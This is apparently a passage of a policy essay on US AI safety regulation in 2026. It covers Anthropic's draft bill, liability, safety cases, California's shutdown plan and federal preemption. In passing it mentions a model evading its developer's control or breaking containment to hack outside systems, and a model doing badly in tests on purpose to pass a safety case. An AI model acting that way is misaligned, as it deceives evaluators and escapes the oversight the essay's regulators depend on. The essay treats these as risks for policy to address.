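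Governor Newsom raised a different objection when he vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. He wrote that a law aimed at the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous (PYMNTS, *Newsom Vetoes Controversial CA AI Bill*). That is a fair criticism of any compute threshold, but it is a reason to cover more models. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold.

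### Voluntary promises

The White House accord of 29 September is the main voluntary alternative. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor with wide access might notice an undeclared project or a safety team that had no chips. But a company that kept its auditor away from a project would only be breaking a promise, and the accord doesn't bind start-ups that haven't signed it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the accord but argues that one company breaking its commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

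Earlier that month Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, the legislators behind the three state laws, asked the companies to agree to something stricter, a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework. Under the proposal, described in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, developers would negotiate a common pace for building stronger models until safety research caught up, and independent outsiders would check that they kept to it.

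A pact of this kind could slow the race between developers, but each developer would still have a motive to cheat. The pact would therefore need penalties as well as inspectors. Competitors who agree to hold back their products might also break antitrust law unless the government approves the agreement. The legislators say the pact would not replace state, federal or international action.

### Anthropic's draft bill

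Anthropic wants binding federal rules, but its first draft set a high bar for using them. On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that the company had been showing the draft to members of Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, it would work like this:

1. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer may pay them, but not according to the result.
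2. An evaluator who finds an "imminent enumerated risk" must tell the department within 72 hours.
3. The department may then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.
4. The judge may do so only if the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

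No other federal agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

The draft turns a framework that Anthropic published in June into legal language. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that framework covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion. Unlike the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, it would therefore cover the start-up with nothing to sell once it spent enough on research.

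The press accounts mention no duty to announce a training run, but a developer would have to let evaluators in, and hiding a large model from them would be risky. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said in a statement that the draft lets a court halt a model's internal use and requires developers to report any model that breaks containment and gets into outside systems. By his account, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

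thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints the statement and objects that the attack would not have triggered anything, because nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. That seems wrong about reporting but probably right about the power to halt a model. The Commerce Department could argue that a model which had hacked one company might soon hack a hospital network, since the test concerns future harm. A judge would want evidence, and as thezvi points out, the government's only view inside the developer would probably come from an evaluator the developer had chosen.

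thezvi would let the government stop a model first and argue about it in court afterwards. Cimino replies that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. The June export-control order gives both of them some support. It took effect quickly, but it also kept Anthropic's most advanced models offline for nearly three weeks.

As reported, the draft has no minimum for safety spending. A developer could underfund its safety team and still comply, as long as it tested its models and published its plans, and evaluators found no imminent danger.

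### Amodei's five principles

Amodei has asked for stronger rules each year. In June 2025 he wanted a federal transparency standard, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. A year later he wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). On 30 November 2026 he proposed five principles for legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists them:

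- Developers must assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers must examine models, and the government may block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- A developer may have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
- Developers must meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

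If developers had to file the first assessment with an agency, officials would learn of each run before it began, much as they would under a ban on secret training. Developers would also find it hard to hide a run from evaluators who had an employee's access. The last principle is an alternative to a minimum safety share. A developer that neglected safety would have its next model blocked, regardless of how much it had spent on safety.

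Anthropic has begun to do some of this voluntarily. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and it plans to test a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others are to follow.

Bullock agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. In comments that Common Dreams reprints, he points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted is the October draft, which did not attempt what the essay describes. Cimino said that month that some of Amodei's ideas were too new to put into legislative language. Bullock suggests that somebody write the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

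### Reasonable care

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been discussing a looser standard called a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Reuters reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was meeting this standard and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the three senators had drafted a bill by mid-October.

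American courts have a well-known test for reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a person is careless to skip a precaution if

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

If extra safety research would cost a developer $100 million and cut the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one percentage point, the developer should do it, because it would prevent an expected $500 million of harm. The developer also could not defend itself by showing that its rivals did no more. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios even though most tugs had none, because a whole industry can be careless.

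Unlike a fixed percentage, a duty of care therefore adjusts to the danger. But nobody knows whether a safety project cuts the risk by one percentage point or by a hundredth of one, and at the lower figure the $100 million would be wasted. So a developer could defend almost any budget until something went wrong. The secretary also could not demand proof from developers the government didn't know about.

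### Liability

Under liability law, people can sue a company that has harmed them, and governments can sue on the public's behalf. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In October thezvi described a suit in which eight states seek, besides money, a court order to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. If they won, the court would be imposing something close to a pause on one company.

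Legislators have to decide whether following safety rules should protect a company from such suits. Amodei says it should not. California's SB 813, which sets up a voluntary system of government-approved auditors, takes a middle position. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a court may consider that a company had an audit, but the audit does not decide the case.

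The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to fund safety research without any official having to define it. But a company cannot pay out more than it has. If the start-up with $5 billion took a risk that could cause $500 billion of damage, other people would bear 99 per cent of the possible loss. Liability therefore deters least the sort of company that could most easily stay hidden. The government could make developers buy insurance, but an insurer cannot price the risk of a model it has not been told about.

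### Safety cases

A safety case is the developer's argument that a model is safe for a particular use, and it has to rest on evidence. Suppose the imagined company wants its engineers to rely on its new model. It might claim that the model will not carry out a damaging cyberattack from inside the company, either because the model lacks the skill or because the controls around it would stop an attack. To show that the model lacks the skill, the company would need tests in which experts tried hard to draw out its hacking abilities, and to show that the controls work, it would need trials in which testers attacked them and failed. An assessor would then look for gaps, such as the possibility that the model had done badly in the tests on purpose.

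Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator may not run a platform until the regulator has accepted its case.

Requiring companies to submit safety evidence for approval before using a model would be a better remedy for a neglected safety team than requiring a minimum share of spending on safety. A company without safety researchers would have no evidence to submit and could not use its model, while a company that could make its case cheaply would not have to waste money to reach a percentage. If the law required approval before internal use, it would also make it illegal to use a secret model internally, though officials would still have to find the model.

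A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official inquiry found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. AI developers would be under similar pressure to approve a model they had already paid for, and they understand their models much less well than engineers understand aircraft.

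### Stopping development

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of AI Futures Project think this problem defeats any system that judges models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. Their organisation also published the plan for a 25 per cent safety share. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, says nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from speeding up dramatically.

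Sanders and Casar, whose bill would ban superintelligence, also say that slowing down is not enough. Sanders compares the industry to a driver racing towards a cliff, who should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. On this view, filing a notice does not make a training run safer, and a minimum safety share would still let the developer use most of its compute for the dangerous work.

Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

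A loss of control might be impossible to undo, whereas a society that paused too early could resume development, having lost some years of medical and other progress. So the argument for a pause is strong if the chance of disaster is anywhere near the figures that worried researchers give, even if nobody can prove that the next model will be dangerous. A pause would be the hardest policy to enforce without knowing who was training what, so its supporters have good reason to want a notification duty first.

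### California's shutdown plan

California's plan lies between Anthropic's draft and a pause. Newsom's panel of four experts published its report on 18 November. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that the state could order an emergency shutdown if an AI system posed an imminent danger and its developer could not or would not contain it. The order would stay in force while the company appealed, the reverse of Anthropic's approach. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that developers would have to plan with their cloud providers how to stop training runs, disable agents and cut off access, and that independent bodies would regularly test these plans. The panel admits that a model already running on someone else's servers would be hard to stop.

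Under the plan, officials would learn more about an internal project than they do under current state law. Developers would have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit that work. The imagined company, whose engineers use their model to run experiments, would have to report that use even though no customer had access to the model. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

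For safety teams, the plan relies on outside testing. The state would license auditors and might assign them to developers, because auditors who depend on a company's goodwill may go easy on it. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters. The published recommendations do not mention a minimum safety share, but Senator Josh Becker's separate bill would create one.

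Newsom has had trouble getting the plan passed before he leaves office. On 23 November he said his administration had drafted the legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days. On 1 December he said four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the report. He also said he would issue an executive order the following week so that state agencies could start preparing. He would prefer a special session, but according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026), his successor, Xavier Becerra, is more likely to call one. The new legislature meets for about two hours on 7 December and then breaks until 4 January, the day Becerra takes office, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026).

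Becerra calls the report "a starting point that I will build on" and wants real shutdown powers written into law. But California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 without an urgency clause would not apply until 2028. An urgency clause would let it take effect sooner but, Moses notes, requires a two-thirds vote.

### Companies that might leave

A single state that passes strict rules risks losing the companies it wants to regulate. The Los Angeles Times article *California backs down on AI laws* (2025) reports that technology companies spent millions on lobbying in 2025 and threatened to move elsewhere. Activists said the threats appeared to have worked, because politicians weakened some bills and dropped others. This is evidence that the threats influenced politicians, but it doesn't show that any company would have left. California still has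 the engineers and investors, and a company that moved its head office to Texas would have to persuade its researchers to follow.

Moving out of a state would not free a company from that state's rules on what it sells there. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly caged pigs, wherever the farm was. California might similarly require any company that sells AI services in the state to declare all its large training runs, including those in other states. Few frontier developers would give up their California customers to avoid this reporting. Requiring them to spend a minimum share on safety would cost them far more, and they would have a stronger legal objection to a state regulating their spending outside its borders.

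A state can't use access to its market to pressure a company that sells nothing. If the start-up trained its model in Nevada and kept it there, California would have no sales to block. Only the federal government could regulate such a company wherever in the country it operated.

### Rivals abroad

Even a federal law would not bind developers in China, and opponents fear that American restraint would let them catch up. The length of the delay depends on the rule. Filing a notice would delay a training run by hours at most. A minimum safety share could cause a longer delay if the compute came from capability research. In Gan's model, each percentage point moved to safety delays progress by about three days, so moving 20 points would delay it by roughly two months.

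Amodei wants to widen the American lead so that developers have time to be careful. He would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off Chinese users' remote access to data centres, and protect model weights and secret methods from theft. This is a good plan if the lead lasts. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. If it is, an American developer that races ahead also speeds up China's progress, and better security would protect the lead more than faster training.

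Controlling the supply of chips could also help to enforce American rules abroad. A company that moved overseas to train in secret would still need advanced chips, and the United States and its allies could refuse to supply them. California has no power to restrict exports in this way.

Chip controls would slow China's developers but would not reveal what they were training. To find that out, the American and Chinese governments would need an agreement with inspections. Wiblin thinks stronger controls would improve America's bargaining position if it ever sought an AI treaty. But the controls could also convince China that the United States wanted to win the race rather than slow it. Either way, the American government could not credibly promise to limit its companies' training runs without knowing what those runs were. Requiring the companies to notify it of their runs would therefore be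 useful before any talks and necessary after them.

### When Washington overrides a state

Congress can override state laws, and several federal proposals would override some state AI laws. A Republican plan in 2025 would have blocked state AI regulation for ten years. Amodei objected that this would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan.

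Newer proposals would block state laws but offer federal rules in exchange. Obernolte and Trahan's draft of a broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would block for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does, however it is worded. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law already regulated. A state ban on secret training would clearly regulate development, and a law requiring a minimum share of spending on safety very probably would too.

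Anthropic's draft would override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. A state might still be able to require confidential notice of a training run, since that is none of these. Cimino says the draft would also let states protect children and whistleblowers, and would preserve state liability law.

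Even people who oppose a broad override have a good argument for federal rules. Bullock points out that the federal government has far more expertise than any state and that Illinois cannot realistically run a technical auditing system for companies based elsewhere. He would accept strong federal rules on transparency, incidents and audits if they replaced only the matching state laws. A broad override, by contrast, would stop states from passing new laws until 2029, when the models may be much more dangerous. Congress has so far found it much harder than states to pass AI laws, so a weak federal law could stay in place for years after it was out of date.

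### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, taking seven Senate seats from Republicans, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), which used the Associated Press's race calls. They take over in January. By the next day, Democrats and allied independents had 54 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, with two undecided, and 228 House seats to 139, with 68 undecided (The Indian Express, *US midterm election results 2026*, 2026).

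Trump can still veto whatever they pass, and the day before the election he promised in an interview to become "Mr. Veto". The table shows how many Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party if it had 54 senators, and how many if it had Wiblin's later totals of 56 senators and at least 250 representatives.

| Vote | Needed | Republicans needed, with 54 Democratic senators | Republicans needed, on Wiblin's totals |
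|---|---|---|---|
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 6 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 13 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Depends on the undecided races | At most 40 |

Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have pushed for action. He doubts that a strong bill could overcome a veto unless another incident shocked the country as much as the Hugging Face attack did. Trump told an interviewer that he and the Democrats would "probably make deals".

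A deal might come through a bill that a president cannot easily veto, such as the yearly defence bill. A duty to notify an agency of large training runs would fit in a few pages. A minimum share of funding for safety would need definitions, audits and a regulator to run them, so it would be much harder to add late in negotiations.

Congress could also learn about training runs without passing a law. From January, Democratic committee chairs can summon company executives and question them under oath, and Wiblin suggests asking what models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training and how much compute they are using. A false answer could be a crime. The committees would learn only about companies they already knew of, and they would have to keep asking, because developers would not have to tell them about new runs.
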